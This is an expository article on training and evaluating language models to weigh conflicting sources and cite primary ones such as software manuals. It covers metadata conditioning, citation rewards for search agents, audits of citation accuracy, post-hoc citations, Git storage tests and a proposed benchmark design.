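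A rule about when to stop searching can also affect which sources a model uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier model, advises developers to avoid words like "always" and "never" for matters of judgement, including when to search. Its sample rule for ordinary questions tells the model to start with one broad search and answer from the top results if they contain enough citable support. If those results are ten explainers that agree, the model could follow this rule without opening the official documentation.

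The sample rule allows another search if a required source is missing or the model has to read a specific document, so a developer could make the manual a required source for questions about exact behaviour. The guide also warns against automatically treating a lack of evidence as a factual "no", which is good advice for reading manuals because they often omit rules that the code enforces.

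## Training models to weigh sources and cite primary ones

Instructions about sources had little effect on models in several experiments with news outlets and repeated tables. Training can instead change how a model treats sources before anyone writes a prompt. Researchers have mostly tried this with encyclopedias, news, shops and invented people. None of the studies described here trained a model on explainers that contradict a manual.

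### Web addresses in the training text

Pretraining text usually reaches a model without its web address, so only the wording distinguishes a page of Git's manual from a page on a content farm. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" for the first 90% of training. The model could use the address to predict the text that followed, but it was not trained to predict the address itself.

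The researchers left the addresses out of the last 10% of training because people don't usually supply one with a question. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. Leaving them out of the last 10% raised the average to 56.7%. These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third.

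The averages also rose at three other sizes, though by less:

| Parameters | Average, ordinary training | Average, with addresses | TruthfulQA, ordinary training | TruthfulQA, with addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5% | 51.7% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7% | 56.7% | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion | 59.2% | 59.8% | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion (half the data) | 57.8% | 58.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% |

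TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, is the benchmark that comes closest to testing a conflict between explainers and a manual. Its score rose at 1.6 billion parameters and fell slightly at every other model size. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may not mean much. Still, the higher averages don't show that addresses make a model less likely to repeat popular mistakes.

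The addresses seem to help mainly by grouping documents. Replacing each site's address with a random string left the average at 56.7%, so the benefit didn't depend on the meaning of names like "wikipedia.org". Keeping only the ending, such as "org", lowered the average to 56.2%. Short topic labels written by another model worked about as well as addresses. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups are useful and concentrate on them, or that it may just organise what it learns better, regardless of each group's quality. The addresses would help the model learn more from a manual than from a content farm only in the first case.

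Rare addresses also contributed. The average dropped to 56.4% when the researchers kept only the most common 0.2% of addresses. This matters for manuals, which are often on small sites. Stack Overflow was the second most common site in this dataset, with 0.24% of the documents, but none of the top 50 was a software maker's documentation site.

Starting a prompt with a web address also affects the answers of a model trained this way. On a test of everyday knowledge, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting a prompt with the address of Git's website might produce the manual's account of Git, but the researchers didn't test anything like that.

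Later studies disagree about how well the method works and which labels help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, adding full URLs to 90% of the text throughout training. Their model matched ordinary training after only 60 billion tokens, but the benefit largely depended on including solved examples in the test prompt. The average score was 47.8% with URLs and 46.7% without when the prompt included five examples, and 46.9% and 46.7% when it included none. They also tried the two-phase method and got no improvement, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

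In the same study, rounded quality scores and broad topic labels didn't speed up training. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that more detailed labels do. A quality score with one decimal place reduced the training data needed by as much as a URL did, and freely worded topic descriptions reduced it by about half as much. Using both a URL and a detailed quality score was no better in the end than using one of them. The scores measure educational value, so a clear tutorial with a false explanation could still get a high one.

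### Labels for text worth learning

An earlier experiment shows how a label could direct what a model learns. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. An eighth of the text was useful, meaning it covered each person 100 times. The other seven eighths was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or not at all.

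Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much the models had learned from the useful biographies per parameter. Junk text reduced this amount by a factor of up to 20, even though the models saw the useful biographies just as often. When each useful biography began with the same special token, the reduction was only a factor of two, and it disappeared when each person appeared 300 times instead of 100. Nobody told the models that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend adding domain names to pretraining data, so that models can learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

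But this junk was useless because the models couldn't learn it, and it never contradicted the useful text. When the junk repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, it did no harm. A popular misconception is more like these repeated facts, because many pages make the same easily learned claim. A model might infer from a domain name that a site contains plenty to learn, but not whether the site is right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliable and unreliable tags is more encouraging, since the accuracy of earlier definitions affected later learning, but the differences were small.

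### Teaching a model to name where it learned something

Seeing addresses in training doesn't teach a model to cite them. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to cite its training documents, using 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and add the identifier of the document that contained the answer. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents and tested it on the other half, which it had seen only in pretraining.

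The model did poorly when the identifier appeared only at the start or end of each document. The researchers think the model linked the identifier to the whole document and couldn't recall the identifier from a single fact. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those. It could also learn from a single identifier at the end if it recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

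This training takes a lot of compute. Repeating the identifiers lengthened the text by about 80%, and the model had to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Repeating the identifiers also made the model worse at predicting ordinary writing.

Training models to cite real documents is harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written texts, with titles as identifiers. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's citations were correct when the researchers added the title to the end of each training text, and 2.5% when they added it after every fact. They then generated questions and answers that linked titles to facts and facts to titles, about seven times as much text as the original collection, which raised the figure to 32.6%. For questions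 from the "explain like I'm five" forum, the share of citations that supported the answer rose from 8.9% to 29.3%.

About two thirds of the citations were still wrong, though the strict scoring for scientific papers counted only one document as correct for each question. Combining these remembered citations with citations of retrieved pages generally worked best, and the remembered ones helped most when the search returned poor results.

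To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest giving identifiers only to sources that developers already consider reliable, which for software could be manuals and specifications. This might backfire, because a model that learned a claim from a tutorial without an identifier could cite only the manual. Each fact in their experiment appeared in exactly one document, so the experiment doesn't show which source a model would cite for a fact it had read in a manual and ten explainers.

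### Making repetition matter less

Fine-tuning can correct a specific fault, such as the effect of repeated tables in *Whose Facts Win?*. Schuster and colleagues used two copies of a model. The teacher stayed fixed, while the student learned through a small set of added weights. They wrote each conflict between two tables in two ways, one with each table shown once (U) and one with one of the tables repeated (R). Training minimised

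loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the student's probabilities (q) for answers A and B are from the teacher's (p), and it is zero when they match:

D(p ‖ q) = p_A log(p_A / q_A) + p_B log(p_B / q_B)

The first term keeps the student close to the teacher when nothing is repeated, which preserves its source preferences. The second makes the student answer the repeated version the way the teacher answers the version without repetition.

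Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 60% when each table appears once. The student also gives it 60%, but drops to 30% when the opposing table appears twice. The first term is zero, D in the second is about 0.19, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.19, or about 0.15. The loss would be zero if the student gave 60% in both cases. If the student instead learned to answer 50% every time, repetition would have no effect, but the loss would still be about 0.02 because the student would have lost the teacher's preference for the government's answer.

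The researchers tested this only on Gemma 3 4B, which they trained with newspapers and named people as sources. They then tested it with government agencies and social media users, and added an instruction to consider each source's credibility. Repeating a table with no source now moved the model's preference by 9.55 points instead of 45.9, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for the government over an unnamed source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the model kept 72.5% of it. When the alternative was a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

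The repeated tables were identical, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked in this setting. They don't know whether the method extends to more realistic documents, such as explainers that make the same claim in different words.

The loss doesn't depend on which table is right, so the method would preserve a bad source preference as well as a good one. The researchers don't propose a correct ranking, because they think no single ranking is perfect for every context. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

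### Balancing the training examples

Preference training shows a model a better and a worse response to the same request and makes the better one more likely. Song and colleagues used it in the experiment that made small models favour an invented shop. The training always rewarded the product that met the request better, but the models still learned to use the shop as a shortcut when it had the better product in 80% of the 5,000 examples. When that share was 20%, the models avoided the shop, choosing it over an equally good product 24.5% to 28.5% of the time. At 50%, they had no preference.

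Balanced examples also removed a preference the models already had. Before this training, all three favoured Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

| Training examples in which Amazon had the better product | How often models chose Amazon between equally good products |
|---|---|
| Before training | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 17.7–25.3% |

Suppose a developer collected questions about software and rewarded correct answers. If the manual was right in most of them, the model might learn to accept anything that looks official. Balancing the examples would discourage this, but it could also teach the model that official status means nothing. Ignoring official status is fine when other evidence in the context settles the question, as it did for the products. But when the manual and another page disagree and the model can't check either, the manual's official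 status is evidence in its favor.

Song and colleagues also tested remedies that don't require training, using products whose descriptions lacked a price. Telling the models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with the price hardly changed how often they chose the favoured shop. Telling them that the avoided shop is usually cheap lowered that rate by 7.4 to 22.5 percentage points. But this replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer has to know which shop the model avoids. Supplying the missing price also reduced the preference, and it has neither problem. For software, the equivalent would be to add a version number and a date to each search result.

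### Training with credibility labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, gave the model a credibility label for each document, so that it had to use the labels but didn't have to work out which documents to trust. The labels were high, medium and low. In their tests, they started with how well the document matched the question, lowered the grade if the document was old, and compared the result with a grade for the source:

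credibility = min(relevance after the deduction for age, source reliability)

By this rule, an outdated manual gets a low label even if its source is excellent.

For training, the researchers labelled the documents in about 15,000 examples by relevance alone. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers, had it write explanations that referred to the labels, and fine-tuned models to produce these explanations. They tested the models on questions with many outdated or irrelevant documents and on a news quiz in which three quarters of the articles were fake. The table shows the results for LLaMA 2 7B, whose prompt always included the labels.

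| Fine-tuning | Outdated or irrelevant documents | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Same kind of examples, without labels or explanations | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Examples with labels and explanations | 82.6% | 44.2% |

Learning to use the reliability labels made a big difference for outdated documents, but on the news quiz, ordinary fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement. The quiz labels were unrealistically accurate because the researchers made the fake articles themselves and could mark every one as unreliable. With less certain labels, discarding low-rated documents did worse than keeping them and showing the model the labels. Pan and colleagues attribute this to useful documents being labeled incorrectly.

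Someone still has to assign the labels. *CrEst* (2025) describes a way to estimate credibility without human labelling, based on how much the documents in the context differ from one another. If pages are rated as more credible when they resemble the others, ten copied explainers would score higher than a manual that differs from them.

### Rewards for supported citations

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Two early systems learned to cite pages they had retrieved. WebGPT (2021) used a web browser and human feedback, and GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with verified quotes. Khalifa and colleagues note that systems of this kind don't guarantee that the model relied on the retrieved text.

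Many later search agents were rewarded only for their final answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists Search-R1, which gets a reward when its answer exactly matches the reference answer. *SOAR* (2026) points out that such a reward is the same whether the answer came from retrieved evidence or from the model's memory. The quality of the source doesn't affect the reward either. The survey also lists an "evidence quality" reward, used in R-Search, but it depends on whether a model can get the reference answer from the evidence, so a content farm page with the right answer would get the full reward.

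Newer rewards check the citations themselves. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the citation reward is

citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × format

A language model rates each cited claim as fully, partly or not supported by the cited passage. Its prompt contains the user's question, the claim and the passage, but not the publisher's name, so the model can't penalise a poor source unless the text itself reveals the problem.

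*Dr.Credit* (2026) gives citations 15% of the total reward. Another 70% depends on the report's quality according to a rubric (a list of grading criteria), and the rest on format, length and the number of searches. Its citation reward is

citation reward = 0.4 × valid references + 0.6 × support

A reference is valid if it points to something the agent actually retrieved. Support is the harmonic mean of two numbers, how well the cited sources together support the claim and what fraction of them support it individually. If an answer cites the manual, which fully supports the claim, and an irrelevant page, the two numbers are 1 and 0.5, support is about 0.67, and the citation reward is 0.8. This discourages irrelevant citations, but ten explainers copied from one another would score 1 if each supported the claim.

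Two other methods change when a citation earns a reward or which action gets the credit. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the cited evidence supports each step in answering a multi-step question, and adds a reward for well-supported reasoning only if the final answer is correct. A false explanation would therefore earn nothing, however well a tutorial supported it, but a correct answer could still earn the reward while citing a poor source. *STAMP* (2026) gives credit to the search or page visit that first turned up a document supporting the answer. That document could be the manual, but it could also be a page from a content farm.

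Suppose a model wrongly answers that Git stores only the changes between commits and cites Sault College's tutorial. The tutorial contains that claim, so the citation rewards in *DEEPRUBRIC* and *Dr.Credit* could be as high as for a correct answer that cites Git's manual. The rest of the reward might be lower if the rubric covers how Git stores files. If the model instead answers correctly but cites a content farm that copied the answer from the manual, probably none of these rewards would be lower than if it had cited the manual.

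A rubric could fill this gap. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a language model scores an answer from 0 to 2 on one criterion at a time, and separate rewards cover citations, searches and format. A developer could add a criterion such as "cites the manual for the user's version". This criterion would work well for most questions about Git, but it would reward a mistake whenever the manual was wrong.

### A training example where the manual can be wrong

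A better reward would depend first on whether the answer is correct and then on whether the citation is good evidence for it. One possible formula, which nobody has tested, is

reward = correct × (0.6 + 0.4 × support × fit)

"Correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. "Support" is 1 if the cited passage states or implies the answer and 0 otherwise. "Fit" is 1 if the source is the best evidence available for the question and 0.5 if it is weaker. The numbers are illustrative.

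One training example could pair the question "What does a Git commit record?" with four sources: the manual, a tutorial with the answer "only the changes", another with the answer "a snapshot", and the packfile demonstration from *Pro Git*.

Another question could be about an invented backup program. Its manual says it keeps ten old copies of each file, but the latest version, which the user has, keeps only five. The makers forgot to update the manual. The model sees the manual, an explainer that says "five", and the output of a test on the latest version. The test saves a file 12 times and then lists five old copies.

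| Question | Answer | Source cited | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | Only the changes | Tutorial | 0 |
| Git | A complete snapshot | Tutorial that says so | 0.8 |
| Git | A complete snapshot | Manual | 1 |
| Backup program | Ten copies | Manual | 0 |
| Backup program | Five copies | Manual | 0.6 |
| Backup program | Five copies | Explainer | 0.8 |
| Backup program | Five copies, and the manual is out of date | Test output | 1 |

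The answer "ten copies" scores zero, even though it quotes the official manual accurately. A reward for citation support alone would give it full marks. The answer "five copies" with a citation to the manual scores only 0.6 because the manual says ten. The model may have relied on the test and added the citation because the manual looks authoritative.

A model trained on only these two questions could still learn a shortcut, such as distrusting the manuals of backup programs. Following Song and colleagues, a developer could write a second version of the backup question in which the manual gives five, the explainer gives ten and the test output stays the same. The manual would be right in one version and wrong in the other, and only the test would match the correct answer in both. A third version could add nine paraphrases of whichever page is wrong. The correct answer wouldn't change, so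 the model would learn that the extra pages add no evidence.

Some examples should include no test, because users often ask about programs that the model can't run. If manuals are right 95% of the time and explainers 60%, as in the earlier calculation, a manual that contradicts one explainer is right about 93% of the time. The manual should therefore be right in about 93% of these examples, rather than half, so that the model learns how much to trust it without a test. Developers would have to measure the real share, which would probably be lower for functions that had just changed.

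For training examples about a program's behaviour, the model's developer can find the correct answer by running the program instead of relying on another model, which may have learned the same misconception. Running the program won't show why its makers designed it a certain way. Answers to those questions would need to be based on the makers' discussions, and the best source to cite might be a mailing list.

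Some of the test output should also leave the question unsettled. If it always settled the question, a model could learn to trust anything that looks like the result of a command. Sault College's exercise would be a good counterexample because its result fits both accounts of Git. An answer that cites it as proof of either account should get no credit for support.

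## Checking whether an answer rests on its primary sources

A plausible citation can reveal little about where an answer came from. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. For technical questions, it helps to judge adequacy by both the kind of source and the version it describes, and also to ask whether the model relied on the source at all.

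| Question | A failure in an answer about Git | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | The link leads to an error message | Open it, or look for an archived copy |
| Does it support the claim? | The page is about branches, not storage | Compare the claim with the passage |
| Did the model rely on it? | The model answered from memory and added the link afterwards | Change the passage and ask again |
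| Is it the right kind of source? | The page is a content farm's rewrite of the manual | Find out who wrote it and what they could have known |
| Does it describe the right version? | The page describes Git 2, but the user has Git 3 | Compare version numbers and dates |

A source can pass some of these checks and fail others. Sault College's tutorial exists and fully supports the claim that Git stores only the changes, but it's the wrong kind of source for a question about Git's internals.

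### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure support with two scores. In Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, each citation gets 1 point if the passage supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none of it. Then

citation precision = points / number of citations

citation recall = points / number of sentences

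Here is a short invented answer about Git:

| Sentence | Source cited | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A commit records a snapshot of the whole project. | Git's manual | 1 |
| If a file hasn't changed, Git links to the copy it already has. | *Pro Git* | 1 |
| Git later compresses some objects as deltas, which it does every night. | *Packfiles* | 0.5 |
| This makes Git faster than Subversion. | None | 0 |

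Precision is 2.5/3, or about 0.83, and recall is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. Adding an irrelevant second citation to the first sentence would lower precision to 0.63 as well. Thakur and colleagues would have missed that, because they checked only the first citation in each sentence to save money.

Like the citation rewards in *DEEPRUBRIC* and *Dr.Credit*, neither score depends on whether the answer is true.

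*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of recall called citation thoroughness. It pairs every statement with every source the product lists, finds the pairs where the source supports the statement, and calculates what share of those the answer cites. This can penalise a good choice of source. Suppose a product lists the manual and ten explainers copied from it, and all 11 support a claim. An answer that cites only the manual scores about 9%, while an answer that cites all of them scores 100%.

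### What the audits found

None of the recent audits looks at software documentation separately, so their error rates are only a rough guide to answers about programs.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 23,269 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work. The researchers looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted those without an archived copy as invented. By this test, 3% to 13% of all the addresses were invented. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

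A dead link to a manual may once have worked, because manuals often move when a project reorganises its website. OpenAI's research agent had a fairly high share of dead links (10.1%), but about two thirds of them had once worked. Three newer models had dead-link rates of 4.9% to 16.0%, which fell to under 1% when the models could check links with a small tool while they wrote. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it.

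A working link can still lead to the wrong copy. The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 by giving them excerpts from 200 news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Researchers graded the 1,600 answers by hand and found more than 60% incorrect, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. An ordinary Google search returned the original of every excerpt in its first three results, but some tools linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the tool's maker. A model could similarly cite an outdated copy of a manual.

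*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known audit of whether cited sources support an answer's statements. The audit covered seven models, 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. The method is lenient. A statement passes if any page cited in the answer supports it, even one attached to a different sentence, according to an earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

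Newer models still have this problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported the specific claims only 39% to 77% of the time. Two of the models got worse when the researchers let them use their tools more often:

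| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues think the models had trouble keeping track of so many sources, but some of the drop might come from the scoring. Their software applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, and a longer report could contain more sentences that the writer never meant a citation to cover.

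How a company sets up its product can matter as much as the model. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine products. With ordinary web search, 58.9% of GPT-5's relevant statements had no support in any listed source, and 31.4% of its citations were accurate. In its deep research mode, 12.5% of relevant statements were unsupported and 79.1% of citations were accurate. But deep research doesn't always help, since Perplexity's version left 97.5% of its statements unsupported.

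Research systems often divide the work among several agents, and a claim can lose its source as it passes between them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received in three open systems. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that wrote notes from many results made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences. AI-Q's main agent, which puts the final report together, introduced 84.7% of the errors in those reports. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

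Citation recall rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers gave the main agent original excerpts instead of notes and told it not to use uncited information. For technical questions, that would mean giving the agent the manual's own words, because a qualification such as "Git may later compress these objects" is easy to lose in a summary.

Few audits score answers on the kind of source they cite. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 claims on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine. Credible websites made up 71% of GPT-5's rated sources and 86% of Perplexity's. The ratings apply to whole websites, and the researchers excluded unrated sites, which probably include many software manuals. A credible site can also publish a secondary account. Seo and colleagues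 counted citations unsuited to the subject being discussed, which is closer to what a user of documentation needs to know.

None of these audits checks whether a source describes the user's version.

### How well automated judges agree with people

Most of these figures depend on a language model's judgement of whether a page supports a claim. Researchers have checked these judgements against people's in different ways, so the results aren't directly comparable.

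| Study | Judge | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 | 284 pairs, two labels | 88% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences, six labels | 76% |
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,742 pairs, three labels | 56% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 pairs, two labels | Correlation of 0.62 |

Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with them.

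Human judges also make mistakes. In Thakur and colleagues' study, another person rechecked 537 cases where GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed, and sided with GPT-4o in about half of them and with the original judge in about a third. Agreement between GPT-4o and the human judges rose to 72% on a second set of questions, where the judges could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Seeing the label may have caused some of that increase.

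GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges. It rated 18% of the citations as having no support, while the human judges rated 35% that way, and it often chose "partial support" where they chose "no support". This leniency is a weakness for technical claims, where a sentence may be right except for one condition or version number. But GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the 45 systems in the study in a similar order, with a rank correlation above 0.79, so automated scores are better for comparing systems than for judging a single citation.

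### Citations attached afterwards

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the passage supports the statement and also helped cause the model to write it. A model could instead answer a question about Git from its training and then look for a page that supports the answer, which they call post-rationalisation.

In one test, researchers asked Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents, to answer a question with citations. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked again. The phrase added no new facts to that document. Command R+ cited the document in 12% of cases if it was chosen at random, and in 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it.

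The second figure, which the abstract describes as "up to 57% of the citations", is the share of altered documents that the model cited, so it doesn't show that more than half of ordinary citations are unfaithful. The result does show that a model can cite a document because it contains a matching phrase. A model that took its answer from the manual might therefore cite an explainer because the explainer repeats the words of the question and answer.

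*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers pick a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages but not in the question, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. The model used the passages if the new answer contains the false value, and relied on memory if it contains the original. The researchers discard answers that contain both values or neither.

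Because the edit changes every passage, it can't show whether the model relied on the manual or on an explainer. That would require changing them one at a time. The test also counts a model as relying on memory if the model read the altered passage and rejected it as false, which would be the right response to an error in a manual.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents, including Search-R1, with the models they were trained from on four datasets. The rate of post-rationalisation didn't change significantly in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and rose by 3 percentage points in the other. The agents' training never rewarded them for citing the passage they had used.

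Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for the internal components that produce citations. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reports that changing these components can add missing citations and suppress spurious ones, and that this improved accuracy on questions with several documents.

A reader who opens the link and sees that the passage supports the claim may not care whether the model used the passage to reach its answer. That matters more to a developer who wants answers to change when the manual does. A model that answers from memory and then attaches a manual page will seem reliable until a new release makes the remembered answer wrong.

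### A checking procedure

A person or an agent can check a technical answer in five steps.

1. **Split the answer into claims.** "Git stores snapshots and compresses them every night" contains a true claim and a false one. Models do this well: a doctor who checked 330 statements that GPT-4 had extracted from medical answers found all of them in the originals, with only six others missing.
2. **Trace each claim to its earliest source.** Follow the links, compare dates and look for shared oddities, and count pages with a common origin as one source.
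3. **Match the version.** `git --version` shows which version is installed, and `git help` opens the manual that came with it. If a project keeps its documentation in Git, `git log -S` followed by a phrase finds the changes that added or removed it, and `git tag --contains` lists the releases that include a given change.
4. **Run a test, or read the code.** Choose a test in which the competing accounts predict different results. If no test is possible, read the code for that version, including the functions it calls.
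5. **Record the result and any disagreement.** Write down the claim, source, version and test, along with any source that contradicts the conclusion and the likely reason.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should keep this kind of record, linking each important claim to its evidence and leaving contradictions visible. It also warns that checking must require little effort. A casual question may need only the second and third steps, while a command that deletes files should go through all five.

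### Testing what Git stores

The following commands can settle the dispute about commits, which Sault College's exercise can't. They make a project with two files, change one, and list what Git has stored, both before and after a clean-up.

```
git --version
git init demo
cd demo
seq 1 5000 > numbers.txt
echo "unchanged" > note.txt
git add .
git commit -m "First"
echo "one more line" >> numbers.txt
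git commit -am "Second"
```

git cat-file -p HEAD
git ls-tree HEAD~1
git ls-tree HEAD
git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch-check='%(objectname) %(objecttype) %(objectsize) %(deltabase)'

git gc
git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch-check='%(objectname) %(objecttype) %(objectsize) %(deltabase)'
git verify-pack -v .git/objects/pack/pack-*.idx
```

`git cat-file -p HEAD` prints the second commit, which contains the name of a file listing (a "tree"), the name of the previous commit, the author, the date and the message, but no diff. The two `ls-tree` commands print the file listings for the two commits. `note.txt` has the same object name in both, so Git has reused that object, while `numbers.txt` has a new object name.

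The long command lists every object with its full size and its delta base, the object Git uses to rebuild it. The two versions of `numbers.txt` are 23,893 and 23,907 bytes. Before the clean-up, the delta base of both is a row of zeros, so Git has stored each version independently. If a commit stored only the change, the second version would depend on the first.

After `git gc`, Git stores the older version as a delta against the newer one, as in the *Pro Git* demonstration. The last command shows that the delta takes up only a few bytes.

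The full size stays at 23,893 bytes after the clean-up, so someone who looked only at that column would wrongly conclude that Git never uses deltas. The test covers only one version of Git on one computer, so a reader should also consult the pack format specification.

### A benchmark in which the manual can be wrong

The experiments on repetition, labels and outdated knowledge each cover part of the problem. A benchmark for explainers and manuals would have to combine them and include verified answers. The following design is an untested proposal.

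Researchers could take 400 small open-source programs and make two versions of each that differ in one behaviour, such as whether a backup program keeps ten old copies of a file or five. Two people would run both versions to confirm the answers. The researchers would then write a manual that gives the number as ten and an explainer that gives it as five. Both documents would have the same length and the same other facts, and their headings would be equally close to the question. As in the paired training examples, the manual would be right about only one version. For half of the programs, the manual would describe the original behaviour, in case the model has memorised the program.

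They would vary four things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Version the user has | The manual is right; the manual is wrong |
| Explainers in the context | One; three paraphrases; ten paraphrases |
| Labels | Correct; swapped; none |
| Further evidence | Output of a test; dated release notes; none |

That gives 54 combinations, or 21,600 questions for 400 programs. Questions with no further evidence need separate scoring because the model can't determine which source is right. For these questions, the answer should usually favor the manual and express some doubt.

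For the remaining questions, let r be the share of answers that agree with the manual when it is right, and w the share that agree with it when it is wrong. A model that merely defers to manuals has a high value for both. The difference shows whether it can tell a correct manual from a mistaken one:

discrimination = r − w

Accuracy also depends on how often manuals are right. If that share is m and the model always gives one of the two answers,

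accuracy = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − w)

The table compares three imaginary models.

| Model | r | w | Accuracy if 95% of manuals are right | Accuracy if 80% are right | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the manual | 100% | 100% | 95% | 80% | 0 |
| Always follows the explainers | 0% | 0% | 5% | 20% | 0 |
| Checks the evidence, with some mistakes | 95% | 20% | 94% | 92% | 0.75 |

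If 95% of the manuals are right, a model that always follows them is slightly more accurate than one that checks them. An ordinary benchmark built from good documentation would therefore favour blind deference. The advantage disappears where manuals are less reliable.

Two further scores would measure how much repetition and source labels influence the model. The repetition effect is the change in the probability of the explainers' answer when researchers replace one explainer with ten paraphrases of it, and it should be close to zero. The label effect is the change in that probability when they swap the labels "official manual" and "blog". It should be close to zero when a test settles the question, but not when there is no other evidence.

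A citation would count only if the answer was correct. A good citation would point to the evidence that settles the question, such as the test output. To check whether the model relied on that output, the researchers could change "five" to "seven" in it and ask again. A model that used the test should now answer "seven", or at least report that the output matches neither page.

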